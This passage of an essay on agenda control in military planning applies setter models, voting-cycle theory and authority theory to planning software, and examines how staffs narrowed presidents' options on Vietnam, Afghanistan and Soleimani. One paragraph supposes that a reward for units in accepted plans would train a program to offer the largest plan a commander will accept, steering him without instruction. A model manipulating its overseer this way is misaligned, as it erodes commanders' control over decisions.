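| The staff offers a menu of 8, 9 and 10 | 8 |
| The commander may amend the plan | 4 |
| Rejecting costs the commander 1 | 9 |
| Rejection yields 3 units instead of 0 | 5 |
| The staff wants only 5 | 5 |

Adding plans 9 and 10 to a menu that contains only 8 doesn't change the commander's decision, because the commander likes both less than 8 and less than rejecting everything. A staff that must present three options can therefore meet the requirement without getting a result it likes less. It can add plans that the commander will certainly refuse, as long as it keeps 4, 5, 6 and 7 off the menu.

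Taking away the setter's monopoly has the largest effect. The result is 8 under a closed rule, where the commander can only accept or reject the proposal. An open rule lets the commander amend it, and the result becomes 4.

The setter gains power when rejecting the plan has a drawback of its own, such as delay, even if the plan is no better. If rejecting the plan takes an hour that the commander values at 1 unit, the total loss from rejection rises to 5 and the commander will accept 9. If the hour is worth 2 units, the staff gets its full 10.

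A better fallback has the opposite effect. Romer and Rosenthal point out that, perverse as it sounds, voters may do better if the setter can impose some tax without asking them. If the staff may send 3 units on its own authority, rejection yields 3, and the most the commander will then accept is 5. The staff can no longer threaten that rejection will mean sending nothing, so the commander ends up much closer to the preferred 4.

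In their own illustration, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge and must demolish it before building the new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for its replacement, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the approved budget is so large that every voter would prefer a smaller one, but none of them can propose it.

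Whoever writes a commander's menu of options has the most power in an emergency. A commander can safely reject a bad plan while the brigade is in camp, but will accept almost any plan that gets it out of a position that is about to collapse.

#### Evidence from Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. The limit depended on what each district had raised in 1916, so in many districts it was very low or zero for reasons unrelated to what their schools now needed. The model predicts that those districts will spend more, other things being equal, because their voters face a worse fallback if they reject the proposed budget.

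A later change in the law provided a cleaner test. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending if voters rejected the proposed budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the guarantee sharply limited the setter's ability to use a bad fallback to win large budgets. This is good evidence that the reversion outcome matters in practice, although school budgets are decided every year and voters have months to consider them.

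#### What a setter has to know

The prediction that the setter will offer 8 assumes that it knows exactly what the chooser wants. Suppose the staff isn't sure whether the commander wants 4 units and would accept up to 8, or wants 3 and would accept only up to 6. The commander would accept an offer of 6 in either case. Offering 8 gets 8 units or none, so it beats 6 on average only if the staff is more than 75 percent sure that the commander wants 4. A less confident staff will offer less, and a commander who keeps his or her preferences private may get a better offer.

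Choosers can also be uncertain. Lupia (1992) models voters who know less about a new proposal than about the status quo and are unsure what the setter wants. These voters may hear credible endorsements from others. In a headquarters, the nearest equivalent to such an endorser is an experienced officer who did not help write the plan and whose opinion the commander trusts.

The model leaves out a great deal, and Rosenthal (2012) admits in *The Setter Model* that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It is useful here mainly for showing how much a setter could gain under a given rule. A staff that shares the commander's aims would offer 4.

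### Choosing or rerunning

Teams in the CSBA wargames could choose a plan from the menu or rerun the process with different inputs, but they could not amend a plan. This was a closed rule for the plan and an open rule for the inputs, so each team partly set its own agenda. A team that rejected a menu got another one a little later, which made the reversion outcome much better than the zero in the basic case.

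How much better depends on what a rerun costs and how likely it is to help. Suppose the commander wants 4 units, the best plan on the menu has 8, and a rerun costs as much as 1 unit of error. If the rerun brings up a plan with 4 units, it removes a loss of 4. Otherwise the commander takes the 8 after all and has wasted 1. With a chance q of success, rerunning is worthwhile when

4q > 1

or when the chance is better than one in four. If a rerun costs 2, the chance must be better than one in two. At a cost of 4 or more, no commander should bother.

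This suggests a second explanation for why players so readily accepted what the software gave them. A player who believes the machine has already examined everything will put q near zero, and given that belief, accepting is the right decision. If the belief is wrong, the commander misses the 4-unit plan even without using any of the mental shortcuts that the experiments on order and presentation rely on.

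A closed rule also makes it easier to reach a decision, which matters in war because a team that could edit every plan might still be undecided when the enemy arrived. Romer and Rosenthal observe that a controlled agenda always produces a decision and seems to keep the effort of deciding low, while open competition between proposals may never settle.

The setter model probably overstates the danger in these games. A monopolist would have deliberately kept the 4-unit plan off the menu because the commander was willing to accept 8. The designers built their software to score units by the commander's stated preferences, so it might omit the 4-unit plan because of a crude formula, but not for the monopolist's reason.

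### Steering a group that votes

The most dramatic results on agenda control concern the order in which groups consider options. Suppose three nations share a coalition headquarters and settle disagreements by majority vote. They have four plans for a river crossing: attack the bridge at midnight, attack it at noon, use the ford, or wait.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
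| Nation 1 | Midnight | Noon | Wait | Ford |
| Nation 2 | Ford | Midnight | Noon | Wait |
| Nation 3 | Wait | Ford | Midnight | Noon |

The chair puts midnight against the ford, and the ford wins by two votes to one. The chair then puts the ford against waiting, and waiting wins. In the last vote, noon beats waiting. The coalition attacks at noon, although all three nations would rather attack at midnight. Each nation voted honestly and the chair put every plan to a vote, so the chair produced this result solely by choosing the order of the votes.

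When plans differ along two or more dimensions, such as timing and size, usually no plan can beat every other by majority vote. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that in that case majority preferences form a cycle that covers the whole range of possible plans. Somebody who controls the sequence of votes can then lead the group from almost any plan to almost any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result under fairly weak assumptions about what people want, and showed that the sequence can end at a plan that, like the noon attack, everyone likes less than some alternative.

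When the options differ along only one dimension, the circle usually disappears. If three nations want to send 2, 4 and 9 units, and each prefers numbers closer to its own, then 4 beats every other number and no sequence of votes can defeat it. The setter can still change the result by making a single offer that the nations may only accept or reject. If rejection means sending nothing, the nations wanting 4 and 9 will both vote for 8.

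The theorem shows that a path exists, but not that anybody could find it or that voters would follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that a group is much easier to move towards the centre of its members' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. Members who look ahead can also protect themselves. In the crossing example, if all three nations foresee how the later votes will go, they keep the ford at every stage and the noon attack never passes.

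Foresight doesn't always protect voters from an agenda setter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models sophisticated voters and a setter who cannot commit to future proposals. The setter proposes one policy at a time and adapts each proposal to what the voters have already accepted. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, she still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. A good default therefore doesn't protect a group of voters from this kind of sequential control, although it does protect them when the setter makes a single offer.

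#### The flying club

Plott and Levine tried some of this in practice in their own flying club, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club, which was large, had to decide which aircraft to keep in its fleet. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong, conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

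They also studied agendas experimentally and concluded that, within some range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

Free conversation among committee members may limit the effect. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) accepts that the experiments leave little doubt about the effect, but notes that they clearly demonstrate it only where the rules severely restrict conversation. Officers in a headquarters talk all day. If three of them all preferred midnight to noon, they would quickly discover this by comparing notes, and one would presumably raise it.

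### One commander or several

A single commander with stable preferences will not cycle among the options. Given the same sequence, a commander who ranks the plans as Nation 2 does would choose the ford over midnight, then over waiting, then over noon. Any other sequence would also end with the ford, because the commander would choose the top-ranked plan whenever it came up and then keep it. McKelvey's theorem and the flying club therefore give no reason to think that the sequence of options would mislead such a commander.

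If a staff describes each plan truthfully, it can steer this commander only by leaving an option out. The commander chooses midnight when the ford is not on the list. Likewise, in the setter model, the offer of 8 succeeds only because 4 is missing. Even a penalty for rejecting the menu has no effect unless the staff omits an option. A commander offered 8, 9 and 10 takes the 8 with or without the penalty, so to exploit the penalty the staff must remove the 8 and offer the 9.

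Real commanders have limited time and attention, and their preferences may not be settled until they see the options. A staff can therefore influence them through the order and presentation of options as well as by omission. The effects of order and presentation vary widely, and some barely replicate, whereas omitting an option affects every commander, however careful. This is a good reason to worry more about missing options than about which plan comes first.

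A coalition headquarters resembles a committee when its members decide by majority and no one person can impose a plan, but not when the nations have given one general real authority to give orders. Most coalitions are probably somewhere in between, because each government can withhold its own troops, which gives it something close to a veto.

If every nation can veto a change to the current plan, the chair can no longer lead the coalition to the noon attack. When midnight is the current plan, Nation 1 blocks every alternative. Nation 2 does the same for the ford, and Nation 3 for waiting. Any of these three plans survives once it is in place, so the power lies with whoever wrote the existing plan. The setter model, with each government as a chooser who can say no, is a better guide to such a headquarters than McKelvey's theorem.

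### Formal and real authority

A commander who signs every order has formal authority, the right to decide, but may lack real authority, which is effective control over what the decision is. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) argues that real authority depends on who has the information. A superior who knows too little to prefer a different plan will usually approve the subordinate's, in which case the subordinate has in effect decided.

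As a rough illustration, suppose a commander signs 100 orders and has time to form an independent view on 20 of them. The staff has studied 90, and the two sets overlap only by chance. The staff then knows the matter and the commander doesn't in 72 cases (80 percent of 90), so the staff has real authority over those. If the pace of battle leaves the commander time for only 5, the figure rises to about 86, though the commander still has formal authority over all 100.

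Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that affect subordinates' real authority. Planning software can worsen the overload by producing options far faster than anyone can study them. An army could therefore start requiring a human to approve every plan and still leave that human with less control than before, if it also sped up the planning.

Subordinates show more initiative when they know their proposals will count, which may justify some loss of control by their superior. The transfer of control also does little harm when superior and subordinate want the same thing.

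### Deferring on purpose

A chooser may even gain by giving up the right to amend. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) argues that a committee is more willing to gather information if a closed rule stops the floor from using its findings to rewrite the bill. Both sides can benefit, so a self-interested legislature often restricts its own power to amend.

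In a simple example, a crossing needs 2 units if the enemy is weak and 6 if the enemy is strong, and the two cases are equally likely. The commander wants to send exactly the number needed, while the staff always wants to send one more. Only the staff can find out how strong the enemy is, by sending a patrol, and it considers the effort as bad as 1.5 units of error.

Without a patrol, the commander sends 4 and is off by 2 either way. The staff would have wanted 3 or 7, so 4 differs from their preference by 1 or 3, an average of 2.

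If the commander keeps the right to amend, a patrol lets him or her send exactly 2 or 6 units, always 1 fewer than the staff wants. The patrol would reduce the staff's shortfall from 2 to 1, but that gain is smaller than the 1.5 the staff gives up by sending it, so the staff doesn't send one. If the commander promises only to accept or reject the staff's proposal, the staff can propose 3 or 7 and get exactly what it wants. That is a gain of 2, so it sends the patrol. The commander accepts the proposal because he or she prefers one unit too many to an empty crossing, and is now off by 1 instead of 2.

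The promise helps only while the two sides want similar things. If the staff wanted two units more than necessary, the commander would be off by two even with the patrol and would gain nothing. Keeping the right to amend also works less well when preferences differ, because advice becomes less reliable. *Gilligan Krehbiel (1987)* (2011), a set of study notes, explains that under an open rule, the more biased a committee is, the less precisely the floor can infer the facts from what it hears.

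Gilligan and Krehbiel's case for a closed rule is much weaker for planning software than for people. A committee or a tired staff needs a reason to do the work, but software will search just as thoroughly if the commander intends to rewrite its plan. The commander can therefore have the information and keep the right to amend. An army might still reasonably restrict editing if it makes plans more predictable, as the CSBA designers feared.

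### Whether a machine can set an agenda

In all of these models, the setter wants something, such as a bigger budget or a larger force. A planning program wants nothing, so it seems odd to worry that it will behave like a bureau seeking more money. If agenda control requires a purpose, a machine cannot exercise it, and a commander who picks from the machine's menu faces at worst ordinary software errors.

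The objection is partly right. Suppose a program overestimates the enemy and proposes 6 units when the commander needs only 4. Under a closed rule, the commander accepts the 6. A staff that wanted 10 would have offered 8, the most it calculated the commander would accept. The program doesn't adjust its error to the commander's limits, so the error may well be smaller and is likely to be more consistent. A commander who notices the pattern can enter an enemy estimate one third lower and get 4.

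But a commander who hasn't noticed the bias still sends 6 units, and the two extra units are missing from the rest of the front whether or not anyone intended it. A menu can be skewed without intent, just as a staff college can teach a generation of officers not to think of withdrawing. The commander loses the better plan under either covert control or general bias, but the remedy differs. If the cause is general bias, looking for a culprit won't help, but testing the program might.

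Training can also make software that has no desires behave like a purposeful setter. Suppose a developer gives a program one point for each unit in a plan the commander accepts and nothing for a rejected plan. If the commander wants 4 units, an offer of 4 earns 4 points, an offer of 8 earns 8, the most possible, and an offer of 10 earns nothing. Over many trials, training would push the program towards offering 8, even though nobody told it to exploit the commander.

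A developer is unlikely to choose that reward. A more natural one would give the program a point for any accepted plan, whatever its size. The program would then drift towards the plans that commanders approve most reliably, which would often be familiar ones, and the menu might gradually lose the unusual plans that mosaic warfare depends on.

The other reply to the objection is that the people behind the software do have aims. The designers of the CSBA games, for example, openly banned editing to keep the plans unpredictable. That is agenda control in the ordinary sense, and most commanders would probably support the reason for it.

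A company that sells both planning software and drones would profit if the software's plans used many drones. It could encourage such plans without falsifying anything, by using a slightly generous estimate of how well drones perform. Buyers therefore have reason to check the estimates, though this incentive is not evidence that any vendor has inflated them.

Developers and vendors lack much of the information that a setter has in the setter model. They make most of their choices long before the battle, without knowing what a particular commander will want or how bad the fallback will be. They can bias every menu slightly, but they can't work out what a particular commander would accept on a given night. A company that updates its software during a campaign, using records of which plans commanders accepted, would come much closer to doing so.

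Whoever writes the task orders is even closer to being an agenda setter, because the software only returns ways of carrying out those orders. A commander who wrote the orders set that limit and can change it. If a higher headquarters wrote them, the commander faces an agenda setter that has aims and local knowledge and can decide what happens if the commander refuses. The old theory of agenda control then applies without any adjustment for machines.

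## Menus written by human staffs

Staffs narrowed their superiors' choices long before planning software existed. One objection to concerns about machine-made menus is therefore that the machine changes nothing, because commanders have always chosen from a list someone else wrote. The best-documented tests of this objection involve presidents, since brigade staffs rarely record the plans they drop. Presidents also have more time and more rival advisers than brigade commanders, so a menu that constrains a president would probably constrain a brigade commander more.

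### Options A, B and C on Vietnam

On 1 November 1964 the Viet Cong shelled the US airbase at Bien Hoa and killed four Americans. President Johnson set up a working group to re-examine Vietnam policy and bring him alternatives. William Bundy of the State Department chaired it. He and John McNaughton of the Defense Department drafted its options paper, according to the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*.

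*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, a volume of the Defense Department's classified history of the war, describes the three options:

- Option A continued current operations, added reprisals for major Viet Cong attacks, and resisted negotiation.
- Option B added heavy, sustained military pressure on North Vietnam until it met US demands.
- Option C added milder pressure that would grow in steps, along with a declared willingness to negotiate.

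The group rejected withdrawal almost without discussion because it conflicted with a standing presidential policy of keeping South Vietnam non-communist. It dropped massive escalation, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had favoured early on, because of the risks and costs. The group also briefly considered two fallback positions but developed neither. One would have capped US numbers in South Vietnam and built up a stronger base elsewhere, possibly in Thailand. The other would have bombed the North for a short time as a last effort, blamed the likely failure on the Saigon government, and then negotiated. Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs, insisted that the United States had no fallback position in Southeast Asia, and the final paper played the idea down.

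An earlier paper, from October 1964, had offered more variety. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists five options from the paper, which the group later drew on. Three involved negotiation, including one in which Washington would "wink at" talks among the Vietnamese themselves.

During November the three remaining options grew more alike. Option A gained some low-level pressure on the North, and Option C gained stronger attacks and tougher negotiating terms. Robert Johnson, a member of the group, complained that the new C was little different from B. By the end of the month every option included pressure on the North, and none offered terms that Hanoi might realistically have accepted.

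Option B also became faster and less flexible. The Pentagon history suggests, without claiming proof, that some drafters may have made the military's preferred approach more rigid to discourage their superiors from choosing it. Mustin pointed out that the Joint Chiefs had not explicitly recommended anything so inflexible.

The records conflict on which option the group preferred, but C seems more likely than B. The history's chronology names B, but according to its main text, most members favoured less intense pressure than the military wanted. Ford (1964), the CIA's member of the group, referred on 21 November to "the recommended Option C" in his critique, *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers*.

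Johnson's senior advisers met in late November, and Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, persuaded them to combine an extended option A with the first stages of option C. On 1 December they brought Johnson this single two-phase proposal rather than a choice among A, B and C. He approved the first phase, a slight increase in existing operations. He agreed only in principle to the second, an escalating air campaign against the North, and wanted the South Vietnamese government to improve first.

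For some weeks Johnson's administration did even less than he had approved. The new air missions over Laos began at two a week, with four aircraft each, and stayed at about that level. When the Viet Cong bombed an officers' billet in Saigon on Christmas Eve, the administration refused the reprisal that the first phase allowed. South Vietnam's generals had just purged its civilian government, so the improvement Johnson wanted did not come. US envoys had meanwhile told allied governments to expect bombing, which added to the pressure to bomb. By the end of January Bundy, McNaughton and Taylor all wanted the second phase whatever Saigon did, and the administration began it in February.

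Johnson himself helped limit the options his staff gave him. The policy that ruled out withdrawal was his own, and according to the Pentagon history, the group was probably receiving some guidance from the White House. Officials may have left options out because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that he would refuse them.

### Four troop levels for Afghanistan

In 2009 President Obama complained about the problem. Woodward's *Obama's Wars* describes a meeting on 11 November at which Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented four options for sending more troops to Afghanistan: 85,000, the 40,000 that General Stanley McChrystal wanted, the 30,000 to 35,000 that Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed, and 20,000.

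Obama dismissed the largest and smallest options as unrealistic. He then asked whether Gates's option was McChrystal's without the final brigade, and McChrystal said it was. The chart also showed a decision on that brigade scheduled for December 2010, so Gates's option could still become McChrystal's. "You have essentially given me one option," Obama said. Mullen replied that the military had tried to present a range but believed McChrystal's option was the best.

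The four options varied the number of troops, but Obama was at least as concerned about time. The chart for the 40,000-troop option showed US forces peaking at 108,000 and taking six years to return to the 68,000 already there. Deployment would also take about 15 months, although the military thought the war effort might fail within 12. Obama wanted the troops deployed and withdrawn faster.

When Obama pressed the point, General David Petraeus said he thought all the troops could arrive by the middle of 2010. Petraeus then told his logistics staff that he had written a cheque and needed their help to cash it. Apparently nobody had been hiding a plan for this, and Obama's question made the staff try to produce one.

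Gates told Obama that the military owed him another option. Woodward reports that the military never provided one, and that Obama later acknowledged helping to design one himself. The outcome was about 30,000 more troops, with a strategy review and the start of a withdrawal promised for July 2011. Brookings' *An Obama Story Bob Woodward Doesn’t Tell* gives that date.

Writers disagree about who got their way. A commentary in Common Dreams (2009) argued that Gates and his allies had arranged the options to favor a middle one of about 30,000 troops, and that Obama gave in. The troop number supports this, but the withdrawal date does not, because the chart Obama rejected had no early exit. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, also gives a range of options that ends at roughly 40,000 troops and omits the 85,000 option in Woodward's account.

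A commentary on a Middlebury College site instead blames Obama for asking the generals what they could achieve before telling them what he wanted. The criticism has some merit, although by Woodward's account Obama had asked for three options about ten days before the meeting. Woodward relied on interviews with officials who had reputations to protect, so his version of who said what deserves some caution.

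### The strike on Qassem Soleimani

On 27 December 2019 rockets hit an Iraqi base and killed an American contractor. *Qassem Soleimani death*, a New York Times article republished by Firstpost, reports that officials gave President Trump a list of responses that included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities and Iranian-backed militias. The Pentagon added the killing of Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, to the list mainly to make the other options look reasonable.

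In their account, Trump rejected that option on 28 December and chose strikes on a militia. He then watched protesters attack the US embassy in Baghdad on television, and by 2 January he had chosen to kill Soleimani. A US drone killed him outside Baghdad airport, which astonished senior Pentagon officials. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called some of the characterisations false but did not say which.

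General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, gives a different account in *I carried out the strike that killed Soleimani*, an Atlantic article that Middle East Transparent republished as *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran’s ruthless general*. He writes that he asked about plans for such a strike when he took command in March 2019 and had his staff develop them over the following months. After the rocket attack, he preferred to hit militia logistics sites. He also sent Washington a paper on the risks of killing Soleimani but did not recommend against the strike.

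McKenzie also dates the strike order differently, placing it at a briefing on Sunday 29 December, before the embassy protests. Trump also approved attacks on an Iranian commander in Yemen and an Iranian ship in the Red Sea. McKenzie had forwarded both options without recommending them.

In *Former CENTCOM head's new book reflects on leading most active command*, a television interview with Schifrin and Sagalyn, McKenzie went further and said he had recommended killing Soleimani. This fits his article only if he recommended it later, once Soleimani was on his way to Baghdad. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since McKenzie approved of the result and would want the option to look serious, while anonymous officials who feared a war would want it to look like one they never meant seriously. McKenzie was also in Florida rather than at the Pentagon, so he may not have known why others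 kept Soleimani on the list.

Iran fired missiles at US bases in Iraq a few days later. McKenzie believes the strike restored deterrence and saved lives, though he concedes that small attacks continued.

### The price of a throwaway option

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, made a well-known joke about padded menus in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). He wrote that officials like to offer a choice of nuclear war, present policy or surrender, which leaves the middle option as the only real one. Kissinger ran the committees that decided which options reached Nixon, so he was partly criticizing his rivals.

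US Army officers call such padding "throwaway" courses of action. It is hard to establish how often staffs add them, because planners who do so have good reason not to write it down. The Times reporters said the practice had been frequent at the Pentagon since 2001, but the experiments on officers described earlier did not test for it.

The Soleimani case, if the Times account is right, shows how this kind of steering can fail. An extreme option puts off only a chooser who ranks the risks roughly as the staff does. In the experiments, the decoy was worse than the favoured option in every respect. Killing Soleimani was far riskier than bombing a militia's depots, but it also hurt Iran far more, so a president who cared most about looking strong had a coherent reason to choose it.

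A true decoy also does less harm than an extreme option if the commander chooses it by mistake. In the invented river crossing, choosing COA G instead of D would lower the chance of success by five percentage points, add ten casualties and take two hours longer. Extreme options work by looking much worse than the alternatives, so a staff that misjudges its superior can end up with a much worse plan.

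Suppose the staff wants the president to choose a limited strike over a somewhat worse alternative. Without padding, he has a 60 percent chance of choosing the limited strike and a 40 percent chance of choosing the alternative. Adding an extreme option changes the chances to 70 percent for the limited strike, 27 for the alternative and 3 for the extreme option. If the alternative is worse than the limited strike by g and the extreme option is worse by d, padding helps on average only when

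0.03d < 0.13g

or when the extreme option is less than about 4.3 times as bad as the alternative. If the staff thinks the extreme option might start a war, a 3 percent chance is already too high.

Padding can also fail after it has seemed to work. By the Times chronology, Trump chose the militia strikes instead on 28 December. Then the embassy protests changed what he wanted, and he still knew that he could have Soleimani killed. Leaving the option out might not have helped much, though, because a superior can ask for an option he knows is missing, and McKenzie writes that the president was already very interested in Soleimani.

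Former officials writing for CNAS (2020), a Washington research institute, concluded that bad options considered in haste should never reach the president. Following this advice would prevent another throwaway option from becoming policy, but it would also let the staff decide which options are bad. In 1964, officials dismissed withdrawal from Vietnam by judging it a bad option.

### Comparing human and machine authors

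The three cases support much of the objection. People can produce a menu of nearly identical options without any software, and Obama could not get a better one even when he ordered it. A machine's menu could easily be wider than the ones these presidents received. But using a machine still changes who or what the commander has to deal with, sometimes for the better.

Questioning the menu's author worked in 2009, when Obama established in one exchange that two of his options were nearly the same. Players in the CSBA wargames asked for explanations that their software could not provide. A language model will readily produce one, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the plan. People's explanations are unreliable too. The Pentagon's historians had the papers of Bundy's working group and still could not settle why its options had converged, and nobody could rerun the group without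 Admiral Mustin to test his influence. Software has the advantage that a user can change one input and run it again, as airline pilots did when they relaxed the turbulence setting and got a better route.

Presidents had many rival advisers on both Vietnam and Afghanistan. In 1964 the CIA wrote a critique, and the Joint Chiefs prepared separate written comments (Thomson, 1964, *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*). In 2009 two White House aides privately warned Obama that the Pentagon could try harder. But the rivals of 1964 also bargained with each other, and according to the Pentagon history, their compromises denied the president a real choice. Two planning programs would not bargain, so a commander could read both menus as written, although two language models trained on similar text might omit the same options. The commander would also need access to a second program,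 and a brigade that has lost contact with its superiors may have only one.

Machines are clearly faster. Bundy's group took about three weeks, and in 2009 the military failed to produce the option Obama wanted after ten days' notice and a direct request. The tools in the DASH 3 experiment wrote courses of action in under a minute. At that speed, it is practical for a commander to reject the first menu, provided that the next one differs from it and somebody has time to read it.

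Software is riskier when many commands share it. Suppose 20 brigades each have their own staff, and each staff has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a particular enemy tactic. On average, two brigades will overlook it. If all 20 use one program with the same 10 percent chance, the average is still two, but there is a 90 percent chance that no brigade overlooks the tactic and a 10 percent chance that they all do. An enemy who found that gap could exploit it against all 20 brigades. Human staffs share training and doctrine, so their errors are not independent, but they are unlikely to match so exactly. However, a programmer who finds the flaw can correct it for all 20 brigades at once, which is much easier than retraining 20 staffs.

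Responsibility for an omission is easier to assign to a person than to software. Bundy and McNaughton's names are on the 1964 options paper. In the foreword to Poole and Andrade's official history, *Chairmen in Crisis* (2013), Brigadier General John Shortal writes that the chairman was in good part responsible when military recommendations failed to win approval and prove effective. That judgment came almost fifty years after the options paper. Software could keep a complete list of the plans it generated and discarded, so an inquiry might find the missing option within days, but it would then have to decide whether to blame the commander who approved the plan, the officer who entered the task orders or the company that wrote the scoring formula.

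## How much choice a three-option menu leaves

How much of that blame the commander deserves depends partly on what he or she could have done differently. The argument about menus assumes the commander could have done little differently. Its third premise is that generating, pruning and ordering the options determine more than the final choice does. Testing that premise requires a way to measure how much each step determines.

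### What counts as discretion

Discretion is the range of outcomes a commander can bring about by their own judgment. One way to check for it is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the commander had wanted something else and everything else had stayed the same. If a commander who wants the ford and a commander who wants the bridge would both end up attacking the bridge, neither has any discretion over where to cross.

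The word "actually" rules out options that the commander has no time to use, and "own judgment" rules out guesses. If the three plans on a menu were in a language the commander couldn't read, they could still lead to three different battles, but the commander would be choosing among them at random.

A commander has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but no discretion, when an order needs the commander's signature and the menu holds only one plan. A commander can also bear responsibility for an outcome without having had the discretion to prevent it. For example, an army may blame a commander for losing a battalion when every plan on the menu would have lost it, and never question the planner who dropped the plan that would have saved it.

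Good results are not evidence of discretion either, since the wildfire players lost fewer trees when software took away most of their choices. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why this can happen. In its model, software shows a person some of the available items, the person picks one, and both make mistakes about which is best. Under several models of those mistakes, the best list includes more than one item but not all of them, even when the person and the software are equally accurate.

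Suppose software and a commander each rank three plans. Each puts the best plan first 60 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 10 percent, and their mistakes are independent. Either one alone would choose the best plan 60 percent of the time. If the software drops only the plan it ranks last, the best plan survives 90 percent of the time. When it survives, the commander picks it 75 percent of the time. This is the 60 percent of cases where the commander ranks it first, plus half of the 30 percent where the commander ranks it second, because in that half the software has dropped the plan ranked above it. Together they choose the best plan 67.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.75).

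The gain from working together depends on the person and the software making different mistakes. Donahue and colleagues found that when the person anchors on the software's order, working together always gives strictly worse results.

### The number of options

The simplest measure of a commander's choice is the number of plans on the menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that three plausible assumptions lead to it:

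1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

By the first assumption, a menu with only the bridge ties with a menu with only the ford. Adding "wait" to both leaves them tied, by the third assumption. Repeating this step shows that all menus of two tie, and the second assumption ranks them above all menus of one. The same reasoning extends to larger menus, so menus are ranked only by their number of options. Pattanaik and Xu call this rule naive.

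Counting the options on a menu overstates how much choice it leaves when the options are nearly identical. A menu of attacks on the bridge at midnight, five past midnight and ten past midnight has as many options as a menu of attacking the bridge, attacking the ford and waiting, but it leaves the commander much less choice. The error arises because counting treats each added option the same, whatever else is on the menu. Adding an attack on the bridge at five past midnight to a menu that already has the midnight attack adds almost nothing, while adding it to a menu with only the ford gives the commander a real alternative.

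### Diversity

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, measure a set by the features of its members. Each feature has a weight, and the diversity of a set S is

v(S) = Σ λ_f, summed over every feature f that at least one member of S has

where λ_f is the weight of feature f. Whales and rhinoceroses share the feature of being mammals, which counts only once, so together they add up to less than the sum of their separate values.

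Suppose the bridge and the ford each have a weight of 3, and night and day each have a weight of 1. A menu of three bridge attacks at midnight, 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. scores 4, the same as any one of them alone. A menu of the bridge at midnight, the bridge at noon and the ford at midnight scores 8.

This measure differs from the effective number of types, which was about 1.9 for ten plans made up of eight frontal attacks, one flank attack and one infiltration. With a weight of 1 for each type, those plans score 3 on this measure, because extra plans of the same type don't change the score. A commander who reads all ten plans has three types to choose from. A commander with time to read only two, chosen at random, would see only frontal attacks 62 percent of the time, so the effective number better describes a hurried commander's choice.

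To use either measure, somebody has to decide which differences matter. In a later chapter, *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe add the feature of living in the ocean, which whales share with sharks. If that feature outweighs being a mammal, and the species are otherwise equal in value, a whale and a rhinoceros become a more diverse pair than a whale and a shark. A programmer who lists the features of a plan has to make the same decision.

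The chapter also describes a simpler method, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000 and which a staff could do quickly on a whiteboard. Planners decide only whether each pair of options is similar, then find the smallest number of groups that covers all the options, with every option in a group similar to the others in it. If they consider crossings two hours apart similar and crossings four hours apart different, the attacks at midnight, two and four form two groups.

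Any measure of this kind fails on Kissinger's joke menu of nuclear war, present policy and surrender, because the options are extremely diverse but only one is usable. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) argue more generally that diverse options do not guarantee diverse choices, since everyone may pick the same option if the alternatives are worthless.

One fix is to count only differences the commander might care about, which requires some idea of what he or she might want. *Notes on Effective Freedom* compares menus across a range of possible preferences. One menu offers more effective freedom than another if, for each set of preferences in the range, it has an option better than everything on the other menu. If the range contains only one set of preferences, a menu is worth only as much as its best option, and the other options add nothing. With a different range, the method gives Pattanaik and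 Xu's count. How much the unchosen options matter therefore depends on how sure anyone is about what the commander will want. President Trump's reported change of mind about killing Soleimani shows how quickly a commander's preferences can shift.

### Share of the narrowing

Premise 3 compares the commander's pick with the steps before it, so it requires a measure of how much each narrows the options. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information needed to halve a list of equally likely options, so cutting 1,000 options to one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, while cutting three to one takes about 1.58. A commander who picks from three options drawn from 1,000 therefore does 16 percent of the narrowing, and whoever cut the 1,000 to three does the other 84 percent.

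In general, if the menu has m options from an original n, the commander's share is

log m ÷ log n

which exceeds one half only when n is less than m². A commander with three options does most of the narrowing only if there were fewer than nine to begin with. With ten options on the menu, the limit rises to 100.

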